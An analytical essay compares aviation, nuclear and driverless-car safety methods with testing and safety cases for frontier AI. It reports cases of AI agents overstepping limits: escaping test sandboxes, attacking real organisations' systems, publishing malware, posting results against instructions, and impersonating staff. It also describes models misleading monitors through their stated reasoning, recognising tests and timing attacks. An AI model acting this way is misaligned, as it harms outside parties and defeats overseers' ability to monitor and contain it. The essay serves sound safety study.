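Suppose a month of extra testing would reduce the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and the accident would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The testing is then worth $200 million to the company and $2.2 billion to society as a whole. Suppose also that waiting a month would cost the company $100 million in delayed sales and $400 million in customers lost to a rival that does not wait.

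With a rival close behind, waiting to run the tests would cost the company $500 million and save it $200 million, so it releases the model without them. The rival does the same for the same reason. If a rule makes both companies wait, neither loses customers to the other, and each pays $100 million to save $200 million. Both are better off, so a company might sincerely ask for regulation while declining to act alone. The companies would still prefer a weaker rule than the public would, because most of the damage would fall on other people. Legal liability could narrow this gap, but a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

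Some of the companies' behaviour fits this account. Hashim and colleagues quote Jasmine Sun's report in the New York Times that some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors did not. Amodei rejected the idea and said that the company could pace itself "without shooting itself in the foot". But OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for its rivals, so competition evidently discourages caution without preventing it. When Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the developers to "go ahead" and stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission".

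Binding rules do not remove competitive pressure either. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under the FAA's supervision, and the House investigation found that competition with Airbus had pushed the company to cut costs and keep to its schedule. For AI, a national rule would also leave foreign competitors free to skip the tests. In one model that Hatz describes, better safety work can increase overall risk if it leads companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. In that case, cheaper tests would not be enough, and the rule would also have to limit what companies could release.

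### Who wants which norms

Some people want AI companies to copy only aviation's way of learning from accidents. Others also want risk limits set by people outside the companies, independent checks, and evidence of safety before a model goes into use.

Altman argued for learning from accidents at a conference in San Francisco on September 15, 2026. The News International reports that he called some accidents "unavoidable with new technology" and named the FAA and NTSB as models to copy. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) quotes him as "very confident" that the industry can develop AI safely. 赵 reports in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望* that he credited federal oversight with helping to make flying safe, but said AI companies could make their models safer without anyone forcing them to.

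The comparison with aviation undercuts that last claim. Type certificates are compulsory, and even learning from accidents depends on compulsion, since airlines must report crashes to the NTSB, which can demand evidence.

OpenAI's published positions go further than Altman's remarks. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It also conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports public institutions that evaluate models before deployment, and calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements.

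Anna August, who audits AI systems, wants more than voluntary reporting but does not want to slow anyone down. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), she proposes that developers register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and submit to independent audits that include their test environments. She describes a university chatbot, meant to answer general questions, that had begun opening students' personal records. Engineers fixed it but kept no official record of the incident, so nobody else could have learned from it.

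The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, 2026 is mainly a response to the AI race. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026), and Willison later gave the total as 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter asked for an "option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Someone could sign it without supporting aviation-style approval of each model, or even an immediate slowdown.

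In a September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and organisations such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before internal as well as public deployment. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists pre-release safety evidence, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop development among the gaps in current regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more cautious. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help develop shared standards but says it is not seeking to impose requirements. US Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin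 and Ford, 2026).

An unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows most directly from older industries. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and review safeguards while the companies built their models, much as inspectors do at nuclear plants. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need independent testing before deployment, and contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties.

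This is most of the regime, but it lacks two important parts: a general approval step like a type certificate, and a rule that a developer must explain one model's failure before training the next. The hazard scale may also be harder to copy than it looks. The Department of Energy, whose scale is one of those the proposal draws on, sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, because that limits how much can escape. Nobody has found an equally good measure for AI, so the agencies would have to rely on tests of what each model can do.

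## Can an AI model be tested before release as an aircraft is?

An AI model can only partly be tested as an aircraft is. Before an aircraft first flies, engineers predict its behaviour from its parts, and test flights then check those predictions. Nobody can predict a frontier model's behaviour in this way, so tests have to supply almost all of the evidence. Testing alone can rule out common failures but provides only weak evidence against rare ones.

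### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a model has a fixed probability *p* of failing dangerously each time someone uses it, and that testers run *n* independent trials that resemble real use. The probability that every trial goes well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent:

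(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in *n* trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The last column of this table applies the rule to a service that people use a billion times a day.

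| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Aviation also limits each catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion, but per flight hour rather than per use. In a service used a billion times a day, that rate would still allow about one failure a day. To be 95 percent confident that the service would average no more than one failure in ten years, testers would need about 11 trillion trials without a failure, or 30 years of the service's traffic. A thousand bad recipes a day might be tolerable, so these numbers matter mainly for failures that could kill people.

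In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a program that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

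Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. By the sixth bug, the share of inputs on which the program failed had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent. At the same rate of improvement per bug, the program would have met the target after 23 bugs, but because common bugs show up first, finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years.

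Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run without failing, should give it only even odds of running as long again. If it has run for 1,000 hours, its chance of lasting a million more is about one in 1,000. Much greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a simple design or a close resemblance to a product with a long record.

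A developer's past success is fairly weak evidence of this kind. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, the same reasoning puts the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten safe products in a row therefore leave one chance in 12 that the next will miss its target. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures after each repair. AI developers retrain their models often, and trials of the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

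Computers have since made long tests much easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. AI developers have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers because they can test many copies of a model at once. If a trial takes a minute, one copy would need 5,700 years to complete three billion trials, but 100,000 copies would finish in three weeks.

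The main doubts are whether the trials resemble real use and whether the grader recognises a failure. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for signs of break-ins. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which the company had Claude, its own model, review. If a grader and the model it grades miss the same failures, extra trials won't reveal them.

### How aviation gets around the limit

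For hardware, engineers get around the limit by calculating a system's failure rate from the measured rates of its parts. Physical structures also behave predictably under stress, so a wing that survives 150 percent of its limit load will survive 100 percent. Software has no such margin because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, which testers cannot find by increasing a known stress.

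So aviation only partly avoids this limit for software. The software certification standard does not set a numerical failure rate, because the committee that wrote it found no trustworthy way to estimate one. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators required a very low failure rate and then accepted "some other, insufficient method" of showing it. That method is development assurance, which relies on evidence that the software was developed carefully. It has worked well so far, though nobody could have proved beforehand that it would.

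AI developers cannot rely on either approach, because nobody can yet divide a neural network into such parts or read its weights as a programmer reads code. Bloomfield and Rushby find problems with nearly every step of the traditional process. Developers do not know enough about how a trained model works to specify and verify it properly. They also cannot describe its environment or hazards in advance, because other companies will build it into many different products. Those companies would have to do that part of the analysis.

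### What tests of a model leave out

The rule of three assumes that testers can recognize a failure and that the trials resemble real use, and neither assumption is safe for a general-purpose model. Its developer can write principles for it but cannot list the right response to every request. The same model may draft contracts, tutor children and manage servers, and its users will find new uses after release. Bloomfield and Rushby add that trained operators run many critical systems, whereas anyone can use a chatbot.

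Some of those users are attackers, who search for inputs that get past a model's safeguards. If only one prompt in a trillion works, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and share it. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, and that the expert effort required had risen from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart. Effort is a better measure of security than a failure rate, though it has to be measured again whenever attackers get better tools.

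Copies of a model also fail together. If each of a million agents has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, about one agent fails per day. If a single rare event causes all the failures, all million agents fail at once, on average once every 2,700 years. The average number of failures is the same, and tests of one copy at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. Ordinary software failed this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. AI agents can also coordinate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents did so before the Hugging Face breach.

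Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails at a task may succeed with better instructions, more time or different tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of a restricted test environment, but this one spent an hour finding a way out. It published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour, which appeared only during limited use by its own staff. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also warns that short tests may miss behaviour that develops over time.

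AISI describes measuring what a model tends to do as a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what it can do, because testers have to establish whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. Tests can also come too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testers with only that access could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

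### Tests that reached the real world

Test pilots accept the risk of flying an unproven aircraft, and they usually fly it away from crowds. AI testers try to protect the public by cutting the test environment off from the internet, but this protection failed repeatedly in 2026.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and it used the results to get into a security company's database. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

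Some of these break-ins went unnoticed for months. One happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its search only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not detected anything.

The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attack. This estimate is rough, because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and the search missed some of the relevant records. Still, it suggests that a normal set of tests could easily have missed the problem.

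Anthropic's audits before release missed it because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted area. Similarly, the 737 MAX's tests did not cover the faulty sensor. Anthropic has added a test for this situation, but it also wrote that finding every failure before deployment "remains an unsolved problem".

Independent testers have had the same trouble. In some tests, AISI gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to see what malicious users could do with the models. Its *Incident Report* discloses that agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test.

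Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving Trajectory Labs, a company that tests models for misaligned behaviour. Agents in its tests probed the live website of Epoch, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data. Neely (2026) adds in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the agents had been given an impossible task and told never to give up. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the website, but they twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. Epoch has since proposed that testers obtain informed consent, monitor tests while they run, and report fully afterwards.

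Better engineering would have prevented some of these incidents. Anthropic believes its four would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and its new monitors reliably catch the same behaviour. The Hugging Face breach is more worrying because OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment on their own. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the breach for the testing organisation METR, told Axios that relying on stronger test environments alone was a "losing battle", since agents will be much more capable in six months. Isolation also makes a test less realistic, which a model may notice.

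### Models that recognise tests

An aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model may behave differently if it can detect a test. This ability to detect tests is called evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that a model will behave well only when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. An AI model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

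Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

The newest results, from Anthropic in September 2026, show the opposite danger, that a model may behave worse because it decides that nothing around it is real. In July the company had suggested that its models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation. When researchers reran parts of Mythos 5's session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.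 Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue the task.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so it is hard to say how these models would behave in a real system. The simulation may exaggerate the danger, because a model could be more careful if it concluded that the consequences were real. But the danger is not just an artefact of the test, because Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated.

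Training may contribute to the confusion. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which could lead a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. A model's stated beliefs can also mislead the software that monitors it. One monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the real incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

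### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that much testing is misdirected, because whether an output is harmful often depends on information the model lacks. An email urging someone to click a link could be marketing or fraud, depending on whether the link leads to a shop or a fake bank, and the model that writes the email may never be given the link. A criminal can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters, and that testers should concentrate on giving early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

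Safety engineers generally accept the premise, since they already judge components only as part of a system. But Bloomfield and Rushby draw the more demanding conclusion that someone must analyse the hazards of each use and check the whole system. In the company and government frameworks they examined in 2024, they found only weak forms of assurance followed by adjustments to the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

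The Anthropic incidents provide evidence on both sides. The filters on one of Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth, so the same model can be much less dangerous inside a well-defended product. However, in the same simulated exercise, Claude Sonnet 5 did something severely harmful in 12 percent of runs and Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact ranking, but a gap that large must be partly due to the models.

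Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for misuse, where a person intends the harm, and weaker for an agent that chooses harmful steps by itself. Defences outside the model also help less once a developer has published the model's weights, because anyone can then run it without the developer's filters.

British nuclear regulators found a practical way to apply the systems view. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. If the plant needs more reliability than that, a separate safety mechanism has to provide it. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of one in 10,000, and running that many is feasible. If a model and a guard each met that standard and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million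 demands.

The difficult part is making the check independent. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning was itself a Claude model, so it was far from independent. A simple program that blocks all payments above a fixed amount would be much easier to test and much harder to mislead, but it would protect against far fewer things.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show what a large body of test evidence can achieve for an AI system with a narrower job. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years, driving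 day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. To show a 20 percent improvement, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Fortune reported in November that, by the company's own analysis, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence much sooner. Kalra and Paddock estimated that about 160 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 percent reduction in injuries. Waymo has driven farther than that and reports a much larger reduction.

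The evidence on deaths is still thin. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock's simplest test requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's total is just short of that distance. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. It would be unfair to blame Waymo for those, but the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. Waymo has also updated its software many times, so the record covers several versions of the system.

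Several features of driving make this kind of evidence possible. The task is narrow, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Crashes are easy to detect, and each one usually harms only the people nearby. A company can begin with a safety driver in a few neighbourhoods and expand gradually, much as test pilots expand an aircraft's flight envelope.

Even so, most of Waymo's evidence came from carrying passengers on public roads. Its experience supports Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Chatbot companies could build a similar record for frequent, limited harms such as bad medical advice, if someone reliably counted the failures. They could not learn the rate of mass-casualty attacks this way, because several attacks would have to happen first.

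## Can a safety case do for AI what it does for nuclear plants?

British regulators cannot wait for several reactors to melt down to learn how often meltdowns happen, so they require the operator of a nuclear plant to write a safety case, in which test results are only part of the evidence. AI developers have begun to borrow the method, though it cannot make up for missing evidence. It suits training and internal deployment better than public release, because developers know their own servers and staff far better than they know what their customers will do.

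### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

In 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Today the operator must argue in a safety case that its plant is safe enough, and the regulator can withhold permission at each major step, such as loading the fuel. The operator must update the case when it modifies the plant and review the whole plant's safety every ten years.

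The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. On July 6, 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked out and exploded. The platform's firewalls could resist a fire but not an explosion, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards the blaze. The disaster killed 167 men, a month after a government inspector had visited the platform.

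Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990. He found the government's inspections superficial and recommended that the operator of every platform submit a safety case identifying the major hazards and explaining how it controlled them. Regulations issued in 1992 made this compulsory. The operator now had to explain why its platform was safe, and could not run it until the regulator accepted the explanation, whereas the old system had relied on inspectors to notice that something was wrong.

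British law requires operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that they may stop only when a further improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth. This principle helps less with AI than Feakins and colleagues suggest. They think it could address the problem that even a negligible chance of extinction seems to make the risk infinite. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use, a company would have to spend at least £16 billion to remove that risk. It would also have to know that the chance was one in a million rather than one in a hundred, which no test can establish.

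There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Britain has had no reactor accident as bad as Windscale since 1965 and no offshore disaster as deadly as Piper Alpha since 1992, but such accidents are rare anywhere, and equipment and training also improved. Nancy Leveson complained in 2011 that nobody had carefully evaluated the method. The benefit to a nuclear regulator is clearer, because the operator has to write down its reasoning and others can then find flaws in it.

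### Claims, arguments and evidence

The writers of a safety case start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. They then argue that the evidence supports the smaller claims and that those together support the main one. Many engineers draw the result as a tree. Feakins and colleagues note that by 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such notation.

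An argument that a design rules out an accident can be much stronger than a calculation that the accident is unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a nuclear power station could explode like an atomic bomb. An engineer could calculate that the fuel is very unlikely to come together in the wrong arrangement, but the calculation could be wrong in many ways. It is far more convincing to point out that, by design, the core does not contain enough of the material needed for such an explosion.

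Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter form of safety case called Assurance 2.0. The smaller claims should logically guarantee the larger one, and the writers must flag any gap where they don't. Anyone can attach a doubt, called a "defeater", to any part of the argument. The writers must refute each doubt with its own argument and evidence, or record it as a risk they have decided to accept. Refuted doubts stay on file, so a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the writers answered it. The bar for accepting a case is very high, because no credible new information should be able to change the decision.

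Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what people want to conclude from it. "The model refused all 1,000 harmful requests in our test" is a measurement. "The model will refuse harmful requests from the public" is a conclusion, and somebody has to justify the step between them. One way to judge how much a piece of evidence *E* supports a claim *C* is a formula from the statistician I. J. Good:

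log [P(*E* | *C*) ÷ P(*E* | not *C*)]

The formula compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a safe model passes a set of tests 99 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes 1 percent of the time. A reviewer who began with 50 percent confidence that the model was safe should be 99 percent confident after a pass. If the unsafe model can instead recognise tests and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass should raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 52 percent.

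### A short case for a model in internal deployment

Imagine that a company wants its engineers to use a new model as a coding agent, for 100,000 tasks a day. The top claim is that over the next three months, on the company's own servers and with a fixed set of permissions, the agent has no more than a 1 percent chance of seriously harming anyone outside the company. The company divides this into three claims, with invented numbers:

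| Sub-claim | Evidence | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts serious harm | Behavioural tests, review of training data and graders | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Monitors detect an attempt and stop it in time | Replays of past incidents, shutdown drills | 1 in 100 attempts |
| Isolation contains whatever the monitors miss | Configuration checks, attacks by human testers | 1 in 1,000 missed attempts |

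Serious harm requires all three to fail, so the chance per task is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

Over 90 days the agent performs nine million tasks, which gives a 0.9 percent chance of serious harm. The top claim holds, just.

Developers can collect evidence for the second claim. OpenAI put a model back into a small set of internal situations where it had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything the monitoring missed to be low in severity. The result is encouraging, but it only measures how well the monitoring handles situations OpenAI already knew about.

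The most serious doubt is that the agent may choose when to make an attempt. The multiplication assumes that attempts happen at random, so that most of them face a working monitor and a sound barrier. A capable agent might wait until it found a gap in both. If it made only one attempt in ten million tasks, but every attempt succeeded, the expected number of serious incidents in three months would be 0.9 instead of 0.009. Behavioural tests cannot resolve this doubt, because an agent that waits for an opportunity would also behave well in tests.

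The company could drop the first claim, assume that the agent is hostile, and have skilled people attack the monitors and barriers as the agent might. It could also look for an argument like the one about the reactor core, for example that an agent cannot send data over a connection that does not exist. But a coding agent without connections is not much use, so some of the risk will remain, and a named executive has to decide whether to accept it.

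### The proposals for AI

Most later work builds on two papers from 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument weakens as models become more capable, which pushes developers towards the others. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Marie Buhl and colleagues explained how companies and governments might use safety cases to decide whether a system was safe enough to deploy in a given way. AISI began a research programme on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks.

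Neither paper gave developers a systematic way to find hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from older industries that Leveson helped to develop. Analysts start with the losses they want to avoid, rather than with broken parts, and map which people, teams and programs control which others. For each action a controller can take, they ask how it could be dangerous to leave it out, to take it at all, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Then they work out what could cause each dangerous case.

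Mylius applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The loss to be prevented was the agent sending the company's secret code to outsiders. One control action is to shut the agent down, and an obvious danger is that staff never notice the theft. The analysis also identified a less obvious danger, that staff notice the theft but hesitate because they are under pressure to finish the research and the security team has no authority to overrule the research managers. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve its work. Every component can work as designed in both of these scenarios.

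This shows that STPA can find human and organisational causes, but not that it finds more of them than a rival method would. The original sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have filled the gaps. The effort required seems modest. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

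*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) criticizes AI safety cases mainly for starting too late. A developer finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing terrible. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that nobody would accept the absence of a crash in testing as proof that it is safe.

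Their own sample argument covers two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and a model that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. For each, the developer has to show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards. The sample is an outline, and its evidence comes from published research rather than results for a particular model. It shows what a fuller case would look like, but not that any developer could complete one.

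OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026 deal with the complaint about timing, because they apply before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to write because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring, much like the three claims in the example above. A colleague who did not help write the case then looks for flaws in its argument and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the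 case, such as a new security hole, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers are supposed to look for the root cause by experimenting on the training process, and OpenAI is to publish the findings. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it released them.

The automatic pause removes part of the danger that Mylius identified, because nobody needs the courage to stop a run when an alert goes unanswered. But the pause does not trigger if someone acknowledges an alert and then plays it down. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to internal and external deployment.

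### Cases written to confirm a decision

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft shortly before the fire.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. The fuel and the hot pipe had been dangerously close together for decades, and a careful analysis would have found the danger. Haddon-Cave's review is the best-known account of what engineers call "paper safety", in which the safety case is an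 expensive way of approving something everyone has already decided to do.

An AI company with a launch date clearly risks making the same mistake. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed culture more than missing rules and said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

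Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that safety cases would damage companies' thinking and that companies should publish reports on the risks instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt is objecting to bad ones. This is fair as a definition, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also had a procedure to follow and still produced a bad one. A
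 safety case depends on someone involved wanting to find the flaw and having the power to act on it.

Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object, partly because the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and partly because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither is a strong reason against using both. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases for the same purpose, and writing one would cost very little compared with a frontier training run.

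OpenAI's dissent report is a counter-case of this kind, but its author and everyone with a veto work for the company. At a nuclear plant, the final veto belongs to a regulator that earns nothing from the electricity. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urge the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. OpenAI had just fired all three, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. They dispute the reasons given and say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, dissent reports will become less critical and less useful.

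### Weak evidence and missing hazards

Even a safety case written honestly and without interference would lack good evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that developers have to rely on black-box methods such as random testing and simulated attacks, which give "very low confidence". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing who should audit safety cases before there is anything solid to audit. She notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

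In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method that cut a model's rate of scheming in tests from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Feakins and colleagues cite this as an example of risk reduction, and it may be one. But the OpenAI and Apollo researchers could not rule out that the model behaved better partly because it had become better at recognising tests. By Good's measure, that possibility makes the result worth much less than the tenfold improvement suggests.

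When evidence about a model is weak, Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying less on the model and surrounding it with simpler guards. Nuclear engineers set safe limits for a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, rather than tracking everything that happens inside a reactor core. A separate system shuts the reactor down if a measurement goes outside its limits. An AI developer could limit network access or changes to training code in the same way, but could not easily set limits that catch bad advice or subtly sabotaged research.

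Someone also has to know which limits to set. Bloomfield and Rushby's most serious complaint is that the company and government frameworks they examined skipped hazard analysis and never checked whether the safety requirements covered the hazards. Even "guaranteed safe AI", a research proposal to prove mathematically that a system meets a safety specification, explicitly covered only three of the eight engineering steps, and hazard analysis was not one of them.

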